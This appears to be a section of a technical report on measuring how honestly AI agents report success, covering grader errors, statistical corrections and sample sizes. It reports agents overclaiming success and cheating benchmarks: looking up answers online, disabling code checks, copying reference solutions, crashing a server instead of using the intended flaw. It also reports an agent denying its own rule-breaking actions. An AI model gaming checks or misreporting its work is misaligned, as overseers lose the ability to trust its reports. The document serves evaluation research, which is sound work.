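| The agent says "done". Is it? | True success claims (a) | All success claims (a+b) | Runs weighted to the user's own mix of tasks |
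| How many false claims of success will I receive? | Overclaims (b) | All runs | The same tasks for every agent, weighted to the user's mix |
| When the agent fails, how often does it claim success? | Overclaims (b) | Failed runs (b+d+f) | Failed runs of similar difficulty, with the same weights for every agent |
| The agent says it failed. Did it? | Correct failure reports (d) | All failure reports (c+d) | Feasible tasks, weighted to the user's mix |
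| How often does finished work go unclaimed? | Passed runs without a success claim (c+e) | Passed runs (a+c+e) | Passed runs of similar difficulty, without correct refusals |
| Does the agent give up on feasible tasks? | Feasible tasks declared impossible | Runs on feasible tasks | The same feasible tasks, with results on impossible tasks alongside |
| Do its claims separate good work from bad? | True claims (a) and overclaims (b), as two separate rates | Passed runs and failed runs respectively; J is the difference | Tasks of similar difficulty, ideally with similar success rates |
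| Which agent costs me least? | Overclaims × F, plus runs without a success claim × h | All runs | The same tasks, with the user's own mix and prices |

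## Grader errors and small samples

The rates so far are calculated as if the grader's verdicts were always correct. But graders make mistakes, and an overclaim rate is often based on a few dozen failed runs. Both problems get worse as agents improve.

### How a wrong verdict moves a run

Let β be the share of good work that a grader wrongly fails, and α the share of bad work that it wrongly passes. If an agent truthfully claims success and the grader wrongly fails the run, the run moves from cell a to cell b, and an honest claim looks like an overclaim. A wrong pass hides a real overclaim by moving the run from b to a. The evaluator therefore counts

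measured overclaims = (1 − α)b + βa

Suppose an agent makes 95 true success claims and two false ones, and the grader fails 5% of good work but passes no bad work. On average, the measured number of overclaims will be 6.75 instead of 2, and measured precision will be 93.0% instead of 97.9%. About 70% of the apparent overclaims will be true claims that the grader wrongly failed.

The bias grows with the success rate because a better agent has more successes that the grader can wrongly mark as failures and fewer real failures, so mistakes make up a larger share of the failures the grader records. The next table uses the same grader and an agent that reports success on every task it completes and on 20% of the tasks it fails.

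| Success rate | Share of measured failures that are good work | Measured overclaim rate |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5% | 24% |
| 90% | 31% | 45% |
| 98% | 71% | 77% |

An evaluator using this grader to track successive models would see measured overclaiming more than triple, even though the agents reported their failures the same way throughout.

Wrong passes affect the overclaim rate less. If the grader passes the same share of bad work whatever the agent reports, the counts of overclaims and other failures shrink by the same proportion, and the rate doesn't change. The measured rate will be too low if the grader is more likely to pass bad work that the agent also mistakes for good, which seems plausible. Wrong passes also inflate precision and make honest reports of failure look like underclaims.

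### Good work that graders fail

*How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (Dong, Ma and colleagues, 2026) audited 150 runs that five benchmarks had scored as failures. Two language models labeled every run, and two groups of people reviewed 104 of them, including all those on which the models disagreed. The paper concluded that 23 of the 150 verdicts (15.3%) were wrong. In 16 of those cases the agent had done the task, and in the other seven the task was broken. One agent was scored as failing although it had correctly listed five book recommendations from a forum.

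Only the 16 successes that the grader rejected can cause an honest claim to be counted as an overclaim. A claim to have completed an impossible task, such as displaying the battery level of a machine with no battery data, is false however the grader scores it.

The 16 cases are 10.7% of recorded failures, which is not the same as β. Assuming no wrong passes, 10.7% of failures corresponds to a β of about 10% for an agent that the grader passes half the time, and about 1% for an agent that it passes 90% of the time. An evaluator can't apply either figure to a different agent without checking.

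On OSWorld, the desktop benchmark, the audit found that eight of 57 attempts marked as failures (14%) were actually successes. If that share applied to the three-stage agent of Kumar and colleagues, about 10 of its 71 failures would be successes. If the agent had claimed success on all 10, its precision would rise from 81% to 84%, but its overclaim rate would fall only from 90% to 89%, because it claimed success on nearly every task.

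Coding benchmarks have similar faults. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) repaired or removed 480 of the 731 tasks (66%) in a widely used benchmark. Many of the repairs changed details that may never have altered a verdict, so this share is not an error rate. But some of the faults caused correct work to fail. In one task, the instructions told the agent to fall back on a folder's name, and two agents did so, reporting "Sample.app". The hidden test expected "Sample", a requirement that the instructions never mentioned.

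Dan and colleagues note that a growing share of agents' remaining failures comes from faulty tasks. Claude Opus 5 passes 99.4% of the 642 tasks in the repaired version, which leaves about four failures. A grader that wrongly failed 0.6% of good work would produce that many even if the agent completed every task correctly.

### Bad work that graders pass

*The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (Rosset, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) compared three model-based graders with human labels on 140 runs of a web agent. The last two columns below apply the graders' measured error rates to two invented agents. The weaker agent makes 20 true and 60 false success claims, and the stronger agent makes 95 true and 2 false ones.

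| Grader | Bad work passed (α) | Good work failed (β) | Measured overclaims, weaker agent (true: 60) | Measured overclaims, stronger agent (true: 2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebVoyager's grader, GPT-4o | 45% | 24% | 38 | 24 |
| WebJudge, o4-mini | 22% | 33% | 53 | 33 |
| Universal Verifier, GPT-5.2 | 1% | 32% | 66 | 32 |

The Universal Verifier almost never passes bad work, and its count of overclaims for the weaker agent is within 10% of the true number. But it fails nearly a third of good work, so it would count 16 times too many overclaims for the stronger agent. A grader can therefore be strict enough for training agents but still unfit for measuring how honestly a good agent reports.

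Human labels are also uncertain. On a second set of 106 runs, two annotators disagreed about the outcome of 22. An expert on the team also rechecked 30 runs that annotators for another benchmark, AgentRewardBench, had labeled as successes, and judged eight of them (27%) to be failures. In one, the agent was asked to find an item pictured with a desktop screenshot but chose one pictured with a mobile screenshot. The 27% is a share of passes, so it isn't α, although Rosset and colleagues call it a false-positive rate. If a quarter of all runs had passed and no successful run had been labeled a failure, α would be only about 8%. The 27% is also imprecise because it comes from one expert's review of 30 runs, and its 95% interval is 14% to 44%.

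Some graders pass an agent that does nothing. Kang (2025), in *AI Agent Benchmarks Are Broken*, describes a customer-service task from tau-bench in which a user asks to cancel a non-refundable ticket and get the money back. The agent should refuse, which leaves the database unchanged. An agent that stops immediately also leaves it unchanged, so the grader passes both. The idle agent's run would count as a true success claim if it ended with "done" and as an underclaim if it ended with "I couldn't do this".

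Agents can also get a pass by cheating. CAISI, the AI evaluation center at the US standards agency NIST, searched the logs of its own tests for such cases in 2025. It distinguishes finding a solution that should have been out of reach from gaming the grader:

- On Cybench, a set of hacking puzzles, it found three cases in which GPT-5 looked up the answer online and one in which o3 did.
- On SWE-bench Verified, o3 copied from a newer version of the software in two of 498 tasks, while o4-mini passed five by methods such as disabling a check in the code.
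- On CVE-Bench, where agents must exploit a specific software flaw, several models brought about the required effect without using the flaw. GPT-4o took a server down by flooding it with random data.

CAISI found that successful cheating was relatively rare on most of its benchmarks, though attempts were much more common. The models it tested are now old, but the problem persists. While preparing their benchmark, Dan and colleagues found that a frontier model had copied reference solutions from GitHub on 351 tasks it solved. With GitHub blocked, it solved only 237 of them.

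An agent that cheats by copying a bug fix looks more skilled than it is, but its claim "I fixed it" is true because the bug is fixed. If an agent instead cheats by disabling a check and then reports a fix, its claim is false but the grader records it as true, so the confusion matrix undercounts overclaims.

### Do model graders favor confident reports?

When a language model grades the tasks, its errors may depend on what the agent wrote. If a confident "done" makes the grader more likely to mark a failed task as complete, it will miss some of the false reports that the evaluator wants to count.

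In *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, Advani asked five models to judge whether customer-service agents had completed their tasks. For the three models with published figures, runs that ended with completion language scored 0.27 to 0.36 higher, on a scale from zero to one, than runs in which the agent admitted failure. An admission of failure is good evidence that a run failed, so this gap alone doesn't prove bias. In a more direct but preliminary test, rewriting admissions of failure in a confident style changed roughly 20% to 25% of verdicts.

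A randomized test in *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (Li, 2026) found no such effect. Three newer models judged software patches from 21 agents on 100 issues. They saw each patch alone, with the agent's own closing message, or with the same agent's message about another issue. Adding the agent's own message changed the share of failed patches that the judges accepted by −1.5, −0.5 and +0.6 percentage points. The 95% intervals rule out average increases of more than about 3.5 points.

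The tasks may explain the difference. A judge can assess a patch by reading the code, but a customer-service transcript is mostly the agent's own statements. Li also compared including a message with leaving it out, and did not compare confident messages with cautious ones.

A third experiment suggests that model graders defer more to outside authority than to the agent. Brown, Pahwa and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded but Not Immune*, gave graders tools to inspect the work, along with a false note that a domain expert had already reviewed the run. The note overturned up to 40% of their correct verdicts. It had about half as much effect when placed in the agent's part of the transcript. On four of five datasets, notes alleging failure had a larger effect than notes alleging success, so a false note may more easily lead a grader to fail a successful run than to pass a failed one.

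A grader can also accept a false report because it has no way to check it. Mohammadi (2026), in *trajectory-judge*, planted faults in correct customer-service runs, and four of the six kinds left the agent's final reply unchanged. A model that was given only the request and the reply flagged these faulty runs exactly as often as the correct originals. In *The Harness Is the Model* (2026), a study of banking agents, two model judges agreed that the agent had denied its own action in 26% of 287 rule-breaking episodes. A grader that read only the messages would have recorded those episodes as correct refusals.

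Checking the software's state directly is safer than relying on a model judge. In *OpenComputer* (2026), programmed checks agreed with human verdicts on 113 of 120 tasks, while a model judge agreed with them on 95.

The evidence that model graders generally prefer confident wording is mixed, but there is stronger evidence that they treat agents unequally. Li compared judges' decisions on failed patches from 35 coding agents. On the same issues, judges accepted failed patches from the more capable half of the agents 21 to 26 percentage points more often than those from the other half. A model grader could therefore miss a larger share of a strong agent's overclaims than of a weak agent's.

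### Correcting for known error rates

If an evaluator knows α and β, the arithmetic can run backward. With a true success rate s, the grader passes a share (1 − β)s of runs correctly and α(1 − s) wrongly. Solving for s gives

s = (measured pass rate − α) / (1 − α − β)

This is the Rogan–Gladen estimator, which epidemiologists have used since 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives it for model graders. Its denominator is the grader's own Youden's J, which is the share of good work the grader passes minus the share of bad work it passes.

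Applied only to runs with a success claim, the formula corrects precision. In the example with 97 claims, 93.0% divided by 0.95 gives back 97.9%. The overclaim rate needs a correction to both its numerator and its denominator:

overclaim rate = (measured overclaims − β × success claims) / (measured failures − β × all runs)

The factor 1 − α − β cancels, so α drops out. If the 97 claims came from 100 runs and the other three ended in honest failure reports, the measured overclaim rate would be 6.75/9.75, or 69%. The corrected rate is 1.9/4.75, or 40%, which matches the true rate of two overclaims in five failures.

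The correction is sensitive to errors in β when overclaims are rare. If the evaluator used a β of 7% instead of 5%, the corrected number of overclaims in the example would fall from two to slightly below zero. Estimating β to within two percentage points takes hundreds of carefully labeled runs.

A weak grader magnifies errors in the corrected precision or success rate, because the correction divides every error by the grader's J (sensitivity plus specificity minus 1). *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows that this can reverse a comparison between models. On a set of biology questions, the grader's J was much lower for one model's answers than for the other's, and a correction that used the same error rates for both models confidently favored the less accurate one.

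Li found the same problem with successive versions of coding agents. Correcting a new version's score with the old version's error rates raised the average error of the comparison from 3.8 to 19.5 points, and in 59 of 60 comparisons the correction was worse than no correction. An evaluator therefore has to estimate α and β separately for each model. Ideally, the evaluator would also estimate them for each type of report, because the formulas also assume that the grader errs equally often whatever the agent claims.

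Regrading is simpler for a strong agent. In the example, a person would need to reread only about seven apparent overclaims to remove nearly all the bias from successes wrongly graded as failures, then check a random sample of the passes for overclaims the grader missed. The reviewer shouldn't see the first verdict, because the second would then not be independent. When Rosset and colleagues showed annotators their verifier's reasoning, the annotators changed 16.6% of their verdicts on outcomes, nearly always from success to failure, though some of those changes corrected real oversights.

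### Intervals for small counts

Even with a perfect grader, an overclaim rate from a few failures is imprecise. The Wilson interval gives a range of true rates that are reasonably compatible with k overclaims in n failed runs. Unlike the textbook "plus or minus" formula, it works tolerably well for small samples and never extends below 0% or above 100%. With z = 1.96 for 95% confidence, its limits are

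[k + z²/2 ± z√(k(n − k)/n + z²/4)] / (n + z²)

The table gives the intervals for two overclaim rates from the robot tasks of *CodeActionBench*, with Claude Opus 5 in the reference harness.

| | Overclaim rate | Wilson 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 3/20 = 15% | 5% to 36% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 13/38 = 34% | 21% to 50% |

Two intervals can overlap even when the difference between the rates is statistically significant, so the evaluator should calculate an interval for the difference. The observed difference here is 19 percentage points, and combining the two Wilson intervals gives a range of −6 to +38. Astra probably overclaims less, but the range includes zero, so the rates could be equal.

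A count of zero also needs an upper limit. Opus reported failure on none of its 37 passed runs. If its true underclaim rate were r, the chance of seeing no underclaims in 37 independent runs would be (1 − r)^37. That chance is still 5% when r is 7.8%, so Opus could wrongly report failure on about one success in 13. The upper end of the two-sided Wilson interval is slightly higher, at 9.4%.

When Mohammadi told a model judge to check each step, it flagged none of 100 correct runs, which gives an observed false-alarm rate of 0% and an upper limit of 3.6%. If 5% of an agent's runs were faulty, all of the judge's alarms would be right at the observed rate, but only 55% would be right at the upper limit.

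The overclaim rate is harder to measure for better agents because they fail less often. If Opus 5 had overclaimed on two of its about four failures on the repaired coding benchmark, the Wilson interval would run from 15% to 85%, even with 642 tasks. Success rates have a milder version of the same problem. *Agent Benchmarks Stop Ranking Before They Run Out of Tasks* (2026) found that adjacent agents on two leaderboards were statistically tied.

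### Repeated attempts at the same task

The Wilson interval assumes independent runs. Three attempts at hanging the same mug share the same scene, instructions and source of confusion, so an agent that misjudges one failure is likely to misjudge the others. If each task contributes m failed runs and the reports on them have a correlation of ρ, the sample carries about as much information as one that is smaller by a factor of

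1 + (m − 1)ρ

With three failures per task and a correlation of 0.5, the factor is two, so 60 failed runs give about as much information as 30 independent ones. Astra's 20 robot failures came from between nine and 14 tasks, and Opus's 38 from between 16 and 25. The intervals in the table are therefore probably too narrow.

Resampling whole tasks accounts for this. For two models that each attempted the same 25 tasks three times, the procedure, called a cluster bootstrap, works as follows:

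1. Draw 25 tasks at random with replacement, so that some appear more than once and others not at all.
2. For each task drawn, take every run by both models.
3. Calculate both overclaim rates and the difference between them.
4. Repeat a few thousand times. The middle 95% of the differences is the interval.

Using the same draw for both models keeps the comparison on shared tasks, because an unusually confusing task then enters or leaves both samples together. Li resampled this way, with 2,000 draws shared by all agents. Some draws may contain no failures for one of the models, which leaves its overclaim rate undefined, and the evaluator should report how many draws this affects. The method also cannot show uncertainty when a model has no overclaims, since every draw then gives a rate of zero. In that case, an upper limit like the one for 37 runs is more informative, and the number of tasks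 is a cautious choice for n.

When each model makes one attempt per task, McNemar's test is a simple way to compare two models' overclaiming on the tasks both failed. It ignores tasks where both models overclaimed or neither did, and checks whether the tasks where only one overclaimed are split between the models more unevenly than coin tosses would be. A split of eight to two could easily be chance (p = 0.11), while nine to one would be significant at the usual 5% level (p = 0.02).

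### How many failures a comparison needs

Suppose one model overclaims on 20% of its failures and another on 30%. An evaluator who wants an 80% chance of detecting the difference, with a two-sided test at the 5% level, needs roughly this many independent failed runs per model:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.2 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.7) / (0.3 − 0.2)² ≈ 290

The number of runs needed to collect those failures depends on how often the model fails. A model that fails half its runs needs 580 runs, and one that fails 10% needs 2,900. Opus 5, at its failure rate on the repaired coding benchmark, needs about 47,000. Correlated attempts raise these totals, and comparing the models on the same tasks can lower them.

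Most published comparisons are much smaller. In Smyth and colleagues' file reviews, each model with 100 runs had between 53 and 82 failures. With 60 failures per model, a comparison could reliably distinguish a rate of 20% only from a rate of about 43% or more.

Grader errors further increase the number of failures needed to tell two models apart, because good work wrongly marked as failed shrinks the measured difference between them. Suppose both models pass 90% of their runs and claim every success, but falsely claim success on 20% and 30% of their failures. If the grader fails 5% of good work, those rates appear as 45% and 52%. Detecting that seven-point gap takes about 820 measured failures per model instead of 290, so rereading the failures by hand may cost less than running the extra tasks.
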